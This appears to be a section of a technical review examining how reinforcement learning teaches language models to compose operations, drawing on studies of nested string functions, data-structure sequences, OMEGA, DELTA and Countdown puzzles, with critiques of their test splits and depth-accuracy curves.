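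For the problem func_11(func_20("kqz")), the model first answers the simpler question func_20("kqz"), giving "k-q-z". A program puts this answer into the next question, func_11("k-q-z"), and the model outputs "-q-zk". The program then joins the two steps into a worked solution to the whole problem, and the researchers fine-tune the model on this solution without checking whether it is right.

For their RL experiment, the researchers first taught a network of about 14 million parameters to carry out one function or two in a row, including every ordered pair of the 21 functions. They then tried to teach it chains of five. With RL alone, the network never sampled a correct answer, and its accuracy was still zero after it had generated 80 million tokens.

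In other runs, the same network first generated solutions for 512 five-function chains and trained on them briefly. Only 77% of these solutions had the right final answer, but accuracy still rose to 11.5% after this warm-up, and then to 19.2% after RL with half as many generated tokens. The solutions did not all have to be correct, because the warm-up only had to make successes common enough for RL to find. At an 11.5% success rate, about 86% of groups of 16 sampled answers contain at least one success.

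The warm-up mattered less when the starting model already succeeded sometimes. Shin and colleagues ran a similar comparison with Qwen3.5-2B on Python programs that combine three functions. Before the warm-up and RL, the model got 3.3% of these right. RL alone raised this to 54.3%, and RL after the warm-up reached 55.6% with half as many generated tokens.

In the string experiment, the original network may have failed largely because the longer prompt was unfamiliar, and a large pretrained model might handle it better. The network had clearly learned the functions, since it got 77.3% of the five-function chains right when it received each function as a separate question. It didn't have to work out the order either, because during RL and testing a program specified which function came next and repeated the network's earlier answers.

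The method also requires someone to know how to divide the problem into parts. This is easy with nested string functions, because the problem lists them in order. It is much harder in Ma and Anand's grid task, where finding the parts is the main difficulty.

In experiments without RL, Shin and colleagues found three ways training on these self-made answers can fail. One is that the model gets too many of the parts wrong. In a navigation task, the model had to find a route through a row of rooms, and the researchers built training routes by joining the model's own routes through shorter stretches. A network that solved 99.4% of single rooms went on to average 80.9% on rows of 2 to 13 rooms, while one that solved 79.9% of single rooms reached only 19.4%.

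The harm depends on whether the errors fall on the same problems. Suppose each problem has ten parts, the model gets each part right 90% of the time, and any error spoils the whole answer. The model will then answer 90% of problems correctly if the errors always fall on the same problems, about 35% if the errors are independent, and none if no two errors ever fall on the same problem.

The rule for joining the parts can also be wrong. For long additions, the researchers split the numbers into blocks and wrote the sums of the blocks side by side. For 1160 + 2245, the block sums are 11 + 22 = 33 and 60 + 45 = 105, so this rule gives 33105 instead of 3405. It fails because it doesn't carry the 1 in 105 into the next block. Filtering out problems with carries between blocks raised average accuracy on numbers of 8 to 23 digits from 33.5% to 93.7%.

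Finally, correct answers may cover too few kinds of problem. In another task, the network had to find the longest run of a repeated symbol. The longest runs in "01111" and "11200" have four and two symbols, but joining the strings creates a run of six. When the researchers filtered out such cases, no training answer contained a run longer than those in the parts. The network still averaged 97.6% accuracy on strings longer than those in its initial training, but its accuracy was close to zero when a run across the join was three symbols longer than any run in either part.

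A gap like this could be more serious for RL than a moderate number of wrong answers. RL can correct some errors the model learned in the warm-up, but if the warm-up leaves out a kind of answer altogether, the model may never produce one for RL to reward.

### Whether single operations are enough

Yuan and colleagues conclude that knowing the atomic operations is sufficient for RL to teach composition, though they don't claim it is necessary. Their first training stage contained only single functions, and RL on pairs of functions still taught composition.

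Abdulsalam and colleagues had a similar success teaching Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits. The supervised stage showed it how to remove one gate at a time, and RL then produced shortcuts that removed several at once. However, before RL began, the model already solved 39 of 40 circuits that were short enough to simplify gate by gate. It could therefore already chain the steps, and RL taught it to compress them.

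Other studies found that teaching a model only single operations before RL wasn't enough. Ma and Anand's model scored 0% on their grid task after RL when it had learned only single operations beforehand. Shin and colleagues' small network had practised every pair of functions, but it still gained nothing from RL on chains of five.

Shin et al. also found a drawback in an experiment with Bash, a language for giving commands to a computer. They taught Qwen3.5-2B to write 119 commands individually, but trained it on sequences that used only 89 of them. The model got 88% of test sequences right when every command had appeared in the training sequences, and 46% when none had. It could still write the other 30 commands correctly on their own. The experiment used self-training without RL, but it suggests that models combine operations less easily when they have only learned them individually.

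Differences in how often the starting model succeeds explain much of the disagreement. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had been pretrained on a great deal of code with nested functions, and its RL began with compositions of two. Shin et al.'s network had no such pretraining and had to solve chains of five, while Ma and Anand's model also had to find the program. Abdulsalam and colleagues raise a related criticism of the string-function study: its model may already have learned patterns of composition in pretraining. If so, the training on single functions was only part of the model's preparation.

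Training on single operations isn't always necessary either. Kong and colleagues found that a model trained only on depth-3 compositions, in both stages, also learned to carry out each function individually. They recommend teaching the operations through compositions, whereas Cheng and colleagues recommend teaching the skills separately. These positions are closer than they sound, since the separate skills in Cheng et al. already involve chains of facts. But success rates can't explain the remaining difference, because the models that Cheng et al. trained on mixed questions started RL with scores similar to those of the models trained on separate skills and gained much less from it.

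## Choosing which compositions to reward

Once the starting model knows the operations, researchers have to decide which problems to reward during RL. In most testbeds, practice on single operations carries over poorly to compositions. This gives researchers a reason to reward compositions directly, even though single operations are easy to generate and the model often gets them right.

### Single functions or pairs

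Yuan and colleagues ran RL three times from the same starting model. One run used 50,000 problems with a single function, another used 50,000 with two functions, and the third used 25,000 of each. They then tested each model on 256 problems at every depth.

After RL on single functions, the model got about 90% of depth-1 problems right, but less than 25% of pairs and almost no deeper compositions. The two runs that included pairs raised accuracy at depth 3 from about 5% to 30%, and at depth 4 from 1% to 15%, although neither run rewarded compositions of more than two functions.

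Mistakes on individual functions can't explain why the first model did so badly. If it had applied each function correctly 90% of the time and combined them perfectly, it would have got about 81% of pairs and 73% of triples right. Yuan and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to classify the answers to depth-3 problems. More than half of the failures after single-function RL came from ignoring the composition, for example by analysing only one of the functions. Over a third came from misreading how the functions were nested. The starting model failed in much the same way. After RL on pairs, the model no longer ignored the composition, and its most common error was computing a function wrongly.

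This fits what each run rewarded. On problems with one function, stopping after one function is always correct, so RL on those problems doesn't train the model to do anything else. On problems that combine two functions, stopping after the first usually loses the reward.

The mixed run contained half as many pairs as the pairs-only run and did about as well on deeper compositions, so pairs don't have to dominate the training set. Cheng and colleagues used fewer than 10% of the available mixed questions for RL. The training method also matters, since rejection fine-tuning on the same pairs helped Yuan et al.'s model very little.

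The model trained only on pairs still did worse on deeper compositions than its accuracy on pairs would predict. It got 64% of pairs right, which is what it would score if it handled each function correctly 80% of the time. At that rate it would get 51% of triples and 41% of depth-4 problems right, but its actual scores were well below that. Longer intermediate strings may account for some of the shortfall. Whatever the cause, the model had not learned a procedure that works equally well at every depth.

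### The same contrast in other testbeds

He and colleagues made a similar comparison with their five data structures. One model was trained on single insertions or deletions, and another on sequences of them. Each was trained for 30 steps of GRPO, with 128 problems per step and five rollouts per problem. The training problems had lengths of 5 to 10, and the test problems went up to 30.

The main experiments used Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. Practice on single operations helped slightly when the test sequences contained only insertions, but little or not at all when they mixed insertions and deletions. Practice on sequences clearly improved accuracy on the mixed tests. The researchers found the same contrast between the two kinds of practice on mixed sequences with OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and in a small pilot on calling software tools.

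Both models trained on the same number of problems, but each sequence contained 5 to 10 operations, so the model trained on sequences got five to ten times as much practice with operations. This could explain some of its advantage. However, the two models were about equally good at single operations, so the extra practice doesn't seem to have improved that skill much.

The gap was widest for segment trees, where the model has to work on separate branches and merge the results. RL on the individual steps left accuracy close to zero on larger trees. RL on whole trees did much better, although its accuracy also fell sharply as the trees grew.

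This result is weaker evidence about rewards than it appears. All the models were close to perfect on the individual steps, so rewarding those steps could correct few mistakes. The result shows that a model can perform every step and still fail to build the tree, but it barely tests whether improving the steps would help.

Kong and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward, starting from a model that had already had supervised training on worked string compositions of depth 3. They ran 300 steps of RL on either single operations or depth-3 compositions, then tested the resulting models on new compositions of depth 4.

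| Training | Accuracy at depth 4 |
|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 4.8% |
| Followed by RL on single operations | 14.8% |
| Followed by RL on depth-3 compositions | 42.6% |

RL on single operations tripled the score here, so it can help a model that has already practised composing, but rewarding compositions produced almost four times the gain. Small improvements in each step compound over four steps. If errors were independent and equally likely at each step, the three scores would correspond to success rates of about 47%, 62% and 81% per step.

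### How errors accumulate

According to He et al., the contrast arises because errors accumulate over a sequence and because a sequence can lead to inputs that single-operation training rarely includes.

Even if errors are independent, a model that gets each operation right 98% of the time will get 20 in a row right only about 67% of the time (0.98^20).

The 98% is also an average over the training problems. If the model's errors are concentrated on inputs that are rare in training but common in compositions, it will do much worse. He et al. combine both effects in one bound:

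P(failure) ≤ C_T(q) × ε(q)

P(failure) is the probability that the final answer is wrong, and T is the number of operations in the composition. The other terms depend on contexts. In a chain, a context is an operation and its input, such as deleting 2 from a search tree that contains 5, 2 and 8. The same context can be a problem on its own or the fourth step of a longer one.

The distribution q gives the frequency of each context in single-operation training, and ε(q) is the model's average error rate over that distribution. C_T(q) is the coverage factor, which measures how well the training contexts match those in the composition:

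C_T(q) = the largest value, over all contexts c, of [μ_1(c) + μ_2(c) + … + μ_T(c)] / q(c)

μ_t(c) is the probability that context c occurs at step t if the model has made no mistakes so far. The sum is therefore the expected number of times c occurs in a correct solution. Dividing by q(c) makes the factor large when a context is common in compositions but rare in training.

The proof shows that the probability of failure is at most the sum of the error rates at the T steps, because a wrong final answer requires a first mistake at one of them. Each error rate is measured on the contexts that occur at that step, and the coverage factor converts these rates into the error rate measured in training.

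The factor is smallest, at T, when each context is as common in training as in compositions. For the model with 98% accuracy, the bound on failure over 20 steps is then 20 × 0.02, or 40%. This is higher than the 33% for independent errors because the bound also covers the worst case, in which no two errors fall in the same composition.

Poor coverage can make the bound useless. Suppose ten of the 20 steps operate on long lists, but long lists make up only 5% of training. If the two settings otherwise match, the coverage factor is 10 / 0.05, or 200, and the bound is 400%. The model could average 98% in training while getting 40% of the long lists wrong and everything else right. If its errors were independent, it would then get all ten long-list steps right only 0.6^10, or about 0.6%, of the time.

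He and colleagues give an even simpler worst case. A model inserts the numbers from 1 to T into an empty list, one after another, and makes a mistake only on the last insertion. With T = 20, it gets 95% of the insertions right when they are separate problems but fails the whole sequence every time.

In the training data, single-operation problems never start with more than ten items, but when a problem makes ten insertions into a ten-item list, the last insertion acts on 19 items. A model that trains on sequences therefore practises on longer lists as well as longer sequences, and either kind of practice could help it at length 30.

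Segment trees add a difficulty that the bound doesn't cover. When two branches are both ready to work on, the model has to choose one, which it never has to do in a single-operation problem. Even perfect accuracy on single operations therefore doesn't guarantee any level of accuracy on the whole tree.

The bound also assumes that a model is just as likely to get an operation right inside a composition as on its own. He and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the guarantee optimistic. If this assumption held in the string-function study, the model, with 90% accuracy on single functions, would fail at most 20% of pairs, but it failed more than 75%. Unfamiliar strings may explain part of the difference, but the classified errors suggest that the model often behaved differently as soon as the prompt contained more than one function. The bound therefore explains failures on long sequences better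 than failures on pairs.

### Why practice on compositions helps with single operations

Transfer in the other direction is easier because every chain begins with a single operation. If a mistake in that operation always spoils the final answer, a model that gets 90% of compositions right must get the first operation right at least 90% of the time. In symbols,

ε_first ≤ ε_comp

where ε_first is the error rate on the first operation and ε_comp is the error rate on whole compositions. The number of steps doesn't appear, because this argument concerns only one of them. To apply the result to a separate test of single operations, He and colleagues again multiply by a coverage factor, which compares the test with the first steps of the compositions.

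The assumption fails when a later step hides an earlier mistake, as sorting does after a wrong rotation. The guarantee is also weak for a model that is poor at compositions, since 30% accuracy on compositions ensures only that accuracy on first steps is at least 30%.

The experiments show more transfer than this guarantee requires. He et al. found that practice on sequences maintained or improved accuracy on single operations. When Kong et al. trained a model only on depth-3 compositions, adding RL to supervised training raised its accuracy on single functions by 43.7 percentage points. The later steps of a composition probably provide useful practice too.

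### Mathematical skills that did not combine

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether the rule holds for harder skills using *OMEGA*, a set of mathematics problems that programs generate from 40 templates. The problems cover topics from algebra to logic puzzles. In the composition experiments, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on two skills at a time, using 500 problems for each. They then tested it on 20 to 50 problems that needed both skills.

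The model improved on the separate skills, sometimes by a lot. Accuracy rose nearly 70 percentage points from 13% on problems about rotating polygons, and from 6% to 22% on problems about matching patterns of letters. But on most types of combined problems, accuracy rose by about 6 points or less. RL did not improve accuracy on problems that combined greatest common divisors with the roots of polynomials.

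Sun and colleagues suggest that RL made the model overfit to patterns within each skill. Yuan and colleagues suggest instead that the model had no incentive to combine the skills because training never rewarded it for doing so. OMEGA's results can't distinguish between these explanations because it has no comparison run that rewards the model for solving some of the combined problems.

The combined problems also require more than composition as the string-function study uses the term. Sun and colleagues excluded problems that a model could solve by applying one skill and then the other. In one example, the model trains on finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and on finding the real roots of a polynomial. The test problem is to find the greatest common divisor of x^5 + x^3 − x^2 − 1 and x^4 − 3x^2 − 4.

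Comparing real roots doesn't work here because the answer, x^2 + 1, has no real roots. The first polynomial equals (x^3 − 1)(x^2 + 1), whose only real root is 1, and the second equals (x^2 − 4)(x^2 + 1), whose real roots are 2 and −2. The model has to factor the polynomials in a different way, or realise that the method for finding common divisors of whole numbers also works for polynomials. If it fails, it may have lacked this idea, even if it could combine the skills it had practised.

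In one case, the low score may reflect weak pattern matching rather than trouble combining skills. Accuracy on problems that combined polygon rotation with pattern matching rose from 5% to 20%. After RL, the model solved roughly 83% of the rotation problems and 22% of the pattern problems. If a combined problem were equivalent to one of each and the errors were independent, the expected score would be about 18%, close to the 20% observed.

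Sun and colleagues also retrained the model with other skills in place of the original ones for the two pairs that had improved most. Rotation with pattern matching had gained 15 points, and a pair that combined matrices with probability had gained 8. Replacing one skill changed scores by between −1 and +5 points, and replacing both changed them by −3 and −18. They conclude that RL can help with composition when the skills are closely related and well practised. A simpler reading is that training on the skills a test needs works better than training on others.

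The tests are too small to support much more than that. With 20 to 50 problems, a gain of 15 points is three to eight problems, and a gain of 6 points is one to three. The researchers averaged each result over the last five evaluations of a training run, which smooths out fluctuations during training but doesn't add problems to the test.

### Simulations that did combine

A later study by some of the same researchers, *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), had the opposite result. It introduced DELTA, a set of artificial programming tasks. In one, the model writes a program that simulates balls bouncing inside a polygon and returns their positions at a given time.

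The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 1,000 problems from each of six families: rotating balls, rotating containers, moving containers, gravity, several containers, and several balls. A program earned a reward only if it passed every test. The success rate stayed close to zero until around step 200 of 300, then jumped to about 70%.

The researchers then tested the model on combinations it hadn't trained on, such as a moving container with gravity, or several balls with several containers. It solved almost none of these problems before RL and 60–70% afterwards. The paper's appendix describes a narrower version, in which the model trains only on rotating balls and rotating containers and then gets 100 problems with both.

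Sun and colleagues attribute the difference from OMEGA to how the skills combine. In their terms, programming skills combine structurally, because a programmer can merge the code for gravity with the code for a moving container. The mathematics problems require strategic composition, in which the solver must invent new reasoning steps.

That explanation is plausible, but the reward may matter too. Each supposedly single-skill problem in DELTA requires a complete simulation, in which the program moves the ball, detects when it hits a wall, calculates the rebound and repeats this until the requested time. By the standards of the string-function study, these training tasks are already compositions, so RL rewards the model for combining the parts from the beginning.

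The problem format may also make the new combinations easier. An example prompt has separate entries for the containers, the balls, gravity and other changes over time, and it includes the gravity entry even when there is no gravity. A model could learn to write one general simulator and fill in the values from the prompt. Combining two features would then change two of those values and wouldn't require a new kind of program.

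DELTA and OMEGA therefore fit the earlier results better than their headline findings suggest. DELTA rewarded complete programs and tested combinations of features within them, whereas OMEGA rewarded separate skills and tested problems that could require a new idea as well as both skills. The studies also used different models, subjects and amounts of training, so they can't show which difference mattered most.

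Sun and colleagues also tested which easier problems prepare a model for a harder task. They used puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players design factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a programming language for the puzzles, so no model could have seen it in pretraining. In the harder task, the model had to write a program that accepts only tapes containing a certain sequence of colours. The starting model failed every problem in this task, even with 128 attempts at each.

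Two models first practised the same basic puzzles and then different intermediate ones of similar difficulty. One learned to detect repeating patterns on the tape, and the other learned to treat the colours as binary digits and compare the resulting number with a threshold. When RL training moved on to the target task, the first model mastered it almost completely, while the second stayed at a low success rate. The intermediate problems had to involve steps similar to the target's, as well as being of the right difficulty.

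### Which operations and combinations to include

A training set can reward many compositions and still leave out some operations. To test what happens to the missing operations, Kong and colleagues used all 24 string functions in depth-3 compositions during supervised training, then removed eight functions and every composition containing them from the RL stage. After RL, they tested the model on problems that used those eight functions.

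Accuracy was lower at every depth from 1 to 4 when RL left out some of the functions. When the researchers added the missing functions back as single-function problems, accuracy partly recovered, but the improvement didn't extend well to deeper compositions. Adding compositions that contained the missing functions worked much better. The ranking was the same when training continued to 1,000 steps.

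This supports the comparison between single functions and pairs, but also shows that the model's skill at composing depended partly on which functions it was combining. RL had rewarded thousands of compositions of the other 16 functions, and the model had seen the missing eight in worked compositions. If it had learned an entirely general way to combine functions, practising the eight separately should have been enough.

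If the functions are equally common, removing eight of the 24 also removes about 70% of depth-3 combinations, because only (16/24)^3, or about 30%, contain none of those eight. Some of the loss could come from this reduced variety, which makes the result harder to interpret.

The researchers repeated the experiment with routing. Removing one routing mechanism from RL reduced accuracy on new compositions that used it, and adding back compositions with that mechanism largely restored accuracy. Shallower compositions were more effective than deeper ones, probably because the model can make fewer other mistakes on a shallow problem, so the reward depends more strongly on whether it sends the right string to the right step.

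Kong and colleagues explain these results with a theorem about local witnesses. A local witness for a connection between parts of a solution is a training example in which the same parts fit together in the same way. Under the theorem, a model that has learned these connections can combine them consistently in a new problem if every connection in the problem has a witness. For a chain of string functions, this roughly means that a model can handle a new sequence if its training examples included each function passing its output to the next.

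The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the string-function study, the model improved at composing functions that it had never composed during RL. Models can apparently learn something more general than a list of connections between particular operations, even if direct practice with an operation makes them more reliable.

The last choice is how far the RL compositions should overlap with those in supervised training. Kong and colleagues compared four arrangements at depth 3. In the first, supervised training covered all the RL compositions. In the second, RL covered all the supervised compositions and more. The two sets overlapped partly in the third and not at all in the fourth.

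The overlap between the supervised and RL sets made almost no difference to performance on compositions from training. On new compositions, the model did best when the two sets were completely separate and worst when supervised training had already covered everything in RL. The order stayed the same in runs of 1,000 steps. The conclusions also held under different RL settings, such as the number of rollouts per problem and the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are.

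One reason may be that RL has less to change when the model already succeeds. In a related experiment by the same researchers, a model trained only with supervision reached 83% accuracy on depth-3 compositions covered in training and 22% on new ones. When 83% of rollouts succeed, a given choice can be at most 1.2 times (1/0.83) as common in rewarded rollouts as in all rollouts. When 22% succeed, it can be up to 4.5 times as common, so rewards on new compositions can favour useful choices much more strongly.

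Using separate sets of compositions for supervised training and RL may also help because the model trains on more distinct compositions. If each stage covers 1,000 compositions, the model trains on 2,000 when the sets are separate and only 1,000 when they are identical. To show that the benefit comes from novelty during RL, an experiment would have to keep the total number of distinct compositions the same.

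Kong and colleagues recommend that RL reward compositions that supervised training left out. The pairs in the string-function study were of this kind.

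## Holding out compositions and reading the test scores

RL can reward compositions that supervised training left out, so a fair test needs compositions that were in neither stage. Otherwise a model could score well by reproducing compositions it was trained on. A composition can be new in several ways, and what a good score means depends on which of them applies.

### What "unseen" can mean

The table lists the main kinds of test, roughly from weakest to strongest.

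| What is new | Example | Explanation that a good score excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The model has composed these two functions, but not on this string | It memorised the answers |
| Order | Training sorts the letters and then shifts them; the test shifts and then sorts | It memorised a routine for each sequence |
| Combination | Training combines sorting with shifting, and doubling with reversing; the test combines sorting with doubling | It memorised a routine for each group of functions |
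| Operations during RL | The model learned both functions separately, but RL composed neither | RL only improved particular functions or the connections between them |
| Depth | RL uses two functions; the test uses three or more | It learned a routine with exactly two steps |
| Routing | In RL each step receives the previous result; in the test, step 3 receives the result of step 1 | It always passes on the latest result |
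| Structure | RL rewards some arrangements of an arithmetic expression; the test needs a different one | It learned a fixed set of solution templates |

The ranking is rough because a test on new operations and a test at greater depth rule out different explanations, and neither is stronger in every respect.

Test scores depend on whether the compositions are familiar or new, even when both training stages cover every function. In that case, after RL, a model that Kong and colleagues trained correctly answered 99% of familiar depth-2 compositions but only 67% of new ones.

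To test new combinations, researchers usually include every component in training but as few of the test's combinations as possible, as described in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs* (2026). This rule is much like the one Keysers and colleagues applied to SCAN.

A random split can easily break the second part of this rule. Suppose researchers put a random 80% of the 625 ordered pairs of string functions into training. About 80% of the test pairs made of two different functions would then have their reverse in training, so the model would have practised the same two functions together in the other order.

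Shin and colleagues prevent this in their string experiment by keeping all reorderings of the same functions on one side of the split. This matters less for their five-function chains than it would for pairs. Five different functions can be ordered in 120 ways, but the 21 functions make about 4.1 million chains, and RL training uses only 2,048 of them. With a random split, roughly 6% of test chains with five different functions would have a reordering in the training set.

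The rule doesn't stop a test chain from sharing shorter pieces with training. Shin et al.'s starting model had already practised every ordered pair of functions, so the test chains contained no new pairs of neighbouring functions. In their Bash experiment, no test sequence was identical to a training sequence, but 83–99% of the test sequences with three to six commands contained two consecutive commands that formed a training sequence. These experiments are better tests of whether a model can build longer chains than of whether it can connect operations in new ways.

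### The split in the string-function study

Yuan and colleagues hold out whole functions. Their supervised stage teaches all 25 functions, which they then divide into two sets. RL trains the model only on compositions of functions from one set, and the test uses compositions of functions from the other. The paper doesn't give the sizes of the sets, but a nearly even split would use 13 functions in RL and hold out 12. The held-out functions would then make 144 ordered pairs, and RL would have rewarded none of them.

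RL on pairs also gives the model practice with each function in those pairs, so it might score better on new combinations just by making fewer mistakes on familiar functions. The split with held-out functions controls for this, because the model gets no such practice with them. If it improves on those functions, it must have learned something more general, such as how to read nested functions or how to work through a string more carefully.

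With 256 test problems at each depth, the margin of error on a score is at most about 6 percentage points, so a rise from 5% to 30% at depth 3 is too large to be due to chance.

A leak is possible because the published code contains three pairs of duplicate functions under different names. The paper doesn't list the held-out functions, so we can only infer whether the split separated any of these pairs. The sample answers show what five of the labels mean, and each label matches its function's position in the published list, counting from zero. If all the labels follow the list and RL used the first 13 functions, every duplicate pair has one member in RL and one in the test.

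However, one sample problem combines func_2, func_10 and func_14, which come from both halves of the list. If that problem is from the test set, the researchers didn't simply cut the list in two. If they split the functions at random into groups of 13 and 12, there is still about an 89% chance that at least one duplicate pair was separated.

In the worst case, three of the 12 held-out functions would have a duplicate in RL, and about 44% of the depth-2 test problems would contain at least one of the three. Even if the model solved all of those, it would need to solve 36% of the remaining problems to reach its reported score of 64%. The model trained with RL on single functions solved less than 25% of depth-2 problems, so duplicates can't explain the whole improvement. They would still weaken the claim that every function in the test was new to composition, and the true score on new functions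 could be well below 64%. At depth 3, duplicates could account for the whole score, because 58% of problems would contain at least one of the three functions and the model solved only about 30%.

The paper's examples also leave some doubt about the split between training and test. func_2 appears in a sample training prompt and in sample problems that appear to come from the test. If both are genuine, func_2 was used in both training and testing. The prompt is more likely to be a faulty illustration, since it gives func_2 a number as well as a string, while in the sample answers func_2 removes vowels and takes no number.

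The testbed also counts joining two strings with a plus sign as a function, and the sign works as it normally does in Python. In one sample problem labelled depth 2, the program interlaces "vptqj" with "nar", applies func_2 to "xbh", and joins the results to give "vnpatrqjxbh". Func_2 removes vowels, so it leaves "xbh" unchanged. Neither interlacing nor func_2 receives the other's output, so a problem like this doesn't test whether a model can pass one function's output to another. The model still has to handle both parts, though. The model trained on single functions left out "xbh", while the one trained on pairs got the answer right.

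### Reading a depth curve

A plot of accuracy against depth is hard to interpret without a baseline, because errors accumulate even in a model that composes perfectly. The simplest baseline again assumes equally reliable steps and independent errors. If a is the accuracy at depth 2, the expected accuracy at depth d is

a^(d/2)

For the model trained on pairs, a is 64%, or 80% per function.

| Depth | Independent-steps baseline | Reported accuracy |
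|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 64% |
| 3 | 51% | about 27% |
| 4 | 41% | about 15% |

Under the baseline, each extra function should cost the model a fifth of its correct answers. It actually costs about half.

Differences in difficulty between functions don't explain the gap. If a program picks each function at random, the average difficulty of a step is the same at every depth. Differences in difficulty between whole problems would make the curve flatter than the baseline. For example, suppose a model gets every step right on half the problems and 60% of steps right on the rest. It would score 68% at depth 2 and 56% at depth 4, where the baseline would predict 46%. For the curve to be steeper than the baseline, something has to get worse as depth increases.

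One possible explanation is that deeper problems produce longer strings, since twelve of the 25 functions can lengthen a string and only four can shorten one. Another is that the model parses the composition incorrectly more often when it contains more functions.

Yuan et al.'s classification of errors gives a rough idea of how much each contributes. At depth 3, the model trained on pairs answered 28.1% of problems correctly, and in 55% it followed the composition but computed a function wrongly. If both figures are shares of all answers, the model misread the composition or stopped early in about 17%. It followed the composition in the other 83% and got all three functions right in about a third of those. This corresponds to roughly 70% accuracy per function, down from at least 80% at depth 2.

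The decline in accuracy on individual functions therefore seems to matter more. With 80% accuracy per function and the same rate of composition errors, the model would have solved about 42% of depth-3 problems. With no composition errors but 70% accuracy per function, it would have solved about 34%.

These estimates depend on another language model's classifications, and the two kinds of error can be hard to separate. In one sample answer, the model had to remove the vowels from "htoek" and then double each letter. It first doubled the letters of the original word, then corrected the order of the nested operations and started again with "htk". Without that correction, a classifier might have counted the mistake as either kind.

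Kong et al.'s results fit the baseline much better. The baseline predicts 55% at depth 3 from their score of 67% on new depth-2 compositions, and they measured 55%. For a model whose supervised training had left out four functions, the baseline predicts 37%, and they measured 36%.

They used nearly the same functions as Yuan and colleagues, so depth-3 problems don't always cause an extra loss. The important difference may be that their models had practised at that depth, including on strings that two functions had already changed. But the studies also differ in routing and training data, so the comparison is only suggestive.

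### Separating composition from length

Park and colleagues argue that tests at greater depth mix two abilities. They distinguish length generalization, which is applying a known procedure more times, from compositional generalization, which is arranging familiar operations in a new way without making the problem longer. A depth-3 string problem is longer than any pair of operations, so a model's failure on it may have little to do with composition.

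They separate the two with a version of the Countdown puzzle in which the model must use every number exactly once. Each use of addition, subtraction, multiplication or division is an atomic operation. Every four-number puzzle needs three operations, but the operations can be arranged in different ways.

The researchers turn each solution into a tree, with the last operation at the top and the expressions it combines as branches. To get the solution's pattern, they replace the numbers with letters and merge expressions that differ only trivially, such as (A + B) + C and C + (A + B). For instance, 8 + (2 × 9) ÷ 3 becomes A × B ÷ C + D, with three numbers on the left of the final addition and one on the right.

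This makes it possible to compare solutions of the same length. A pattern with four numbers is balanced if the last operation combines two numbers with two, left-heavy if it combines three with one, and right-heavy if it combines one with three. Only patterns whose last operation is subtraction or division can be right-heavy, because the two sides of a sum or product can be swapped to make the pattern left-heavy.

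The usual way of generating Countdown puzzles would have distorted this comparison. A program picks a random tree, operations and numbers, and keeps the puzzle if the answer is a whole number from 1 to 99. It can produce A + B + C + D in 120 ways, from 24 orders of the numbers and five trees, but A ÷ (B − C ÷ D) in only one. Additions and subtractions also give a permitted answer about half the time, while multiplications and divisions do so about 5% of the time. A model could therefore get a high average score by mastering sums. Park and colleagues choose the pattern first, then find numbers that fit it, so all patterns are about equally common.

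The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on puzzles with three and four numbers. A correct expression earned a reward of 0.9, and correct formatting earned another 0.1. Small models often ended up earning only the formatting reward, and the researchers discarded unstable runs.

The models did well on the puzzle sizes from training and partly generalized to larger ones. The table gives the percentage of puzzles that each model solved at least once in 32 attempts.

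| Numbers in the puzzle | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (in training) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 (in training) | 94 | 95 | 98 |
| 5 | 68 | 68 | 75 |
| 6 | 41 | 45 | 45 |

To test new structures at a familiar length, the researchers removed the pattern A ÷ B + C from training, along with the four-number patterns built from it, such as A ÷ (B + C) + D. Before RL, the 1.5-billion-parameter model could write these patterns but very rarely used them on puzzles they would solve. It learned to use them correctly during RL on the other patterns. The three-number pattern appeared before the longer ones, which suggests that the model was building them from smaller parts.

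Training may still have rewarded the held-out patterns, however. Suppose the program generated a training puzzle from 8 + 4 − 5, which gives the model 8, 4 and 5 and a target of 7. The expression 8 ÷ 4 + 5 also equals 7, so a model that tried it would get the full reward. Unless the researchers also removed puzzles like this, RL could have reinforced the held-out pattern directly. Such coincidences would have to be fairly common to explain the whole result, but they make the test less strict than it appears.

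### Which structures models learn first

Park and colleagues also tracked when each pattern first appeared and when it became reliable, meaning that at least 80% of the model's final answers with that pattern were correct. Models produced most five-number patterns at least once early in training but took much longer to use them reliably. Balanced patterns came first, then left-heavy ones, then right-heavy ones.

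The next table shows the percentage of answers with each shape that were correct on four-number puzzles after training. The example patterns are illustrations.

| Shape | Example | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-heavy subtraction | A × B ÷ C − D | 81 | 78 | 84 |
| Balanced subtraction | A × B − C ÷ D | 92 | 89 | 90 |
| Right-heavy subtraction | A − B ÷ (C + D) | 73 | 76 | 86 |
| Left-heavy division | (A × B + C) ÷ D | 77 | 77 | 83 |
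| Balanced division | (A + B) ÷ (C − D) | 88 | 85 | 91 |
| Right-heavy division | A ÷ (B − C ÷ D) | 61 | 76 | 80 |

Balanced patterns score highest in every comparison. They use three operations like the others, but their trees are shallower, with two halves that the model can work out separately. This supports the claim that structure affects difficulty even when length doesn't change.

Left-heavy and right-heavy trees are equally deep, so depth doesn't explain the difference between them. Park and colleagues attribute it to a lookahead bottleneck. For example, one way to make 24 from 3, 3, 8 and 8 is 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3). The model has to write "8 ÷" before it writes the part in brackets, which equals one third. In a left-heavy expression, it can write the complicated part first and then decide what to do with the result.

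But the models can reason before they give a final answer, so they don't have to discover the parts in the order they write them. A model could first notice that 3 − 8 ÷ 3 is one third and then realise that dividing by it would help. The difficulty may be seeing why a fraction is useful. Park et al. report that results from a version of the task with operators written before their numbers support their explanation. They also found a different order of learning under supervised fine-tuning, and conclude that the order comes from RL and not from the puzzles.

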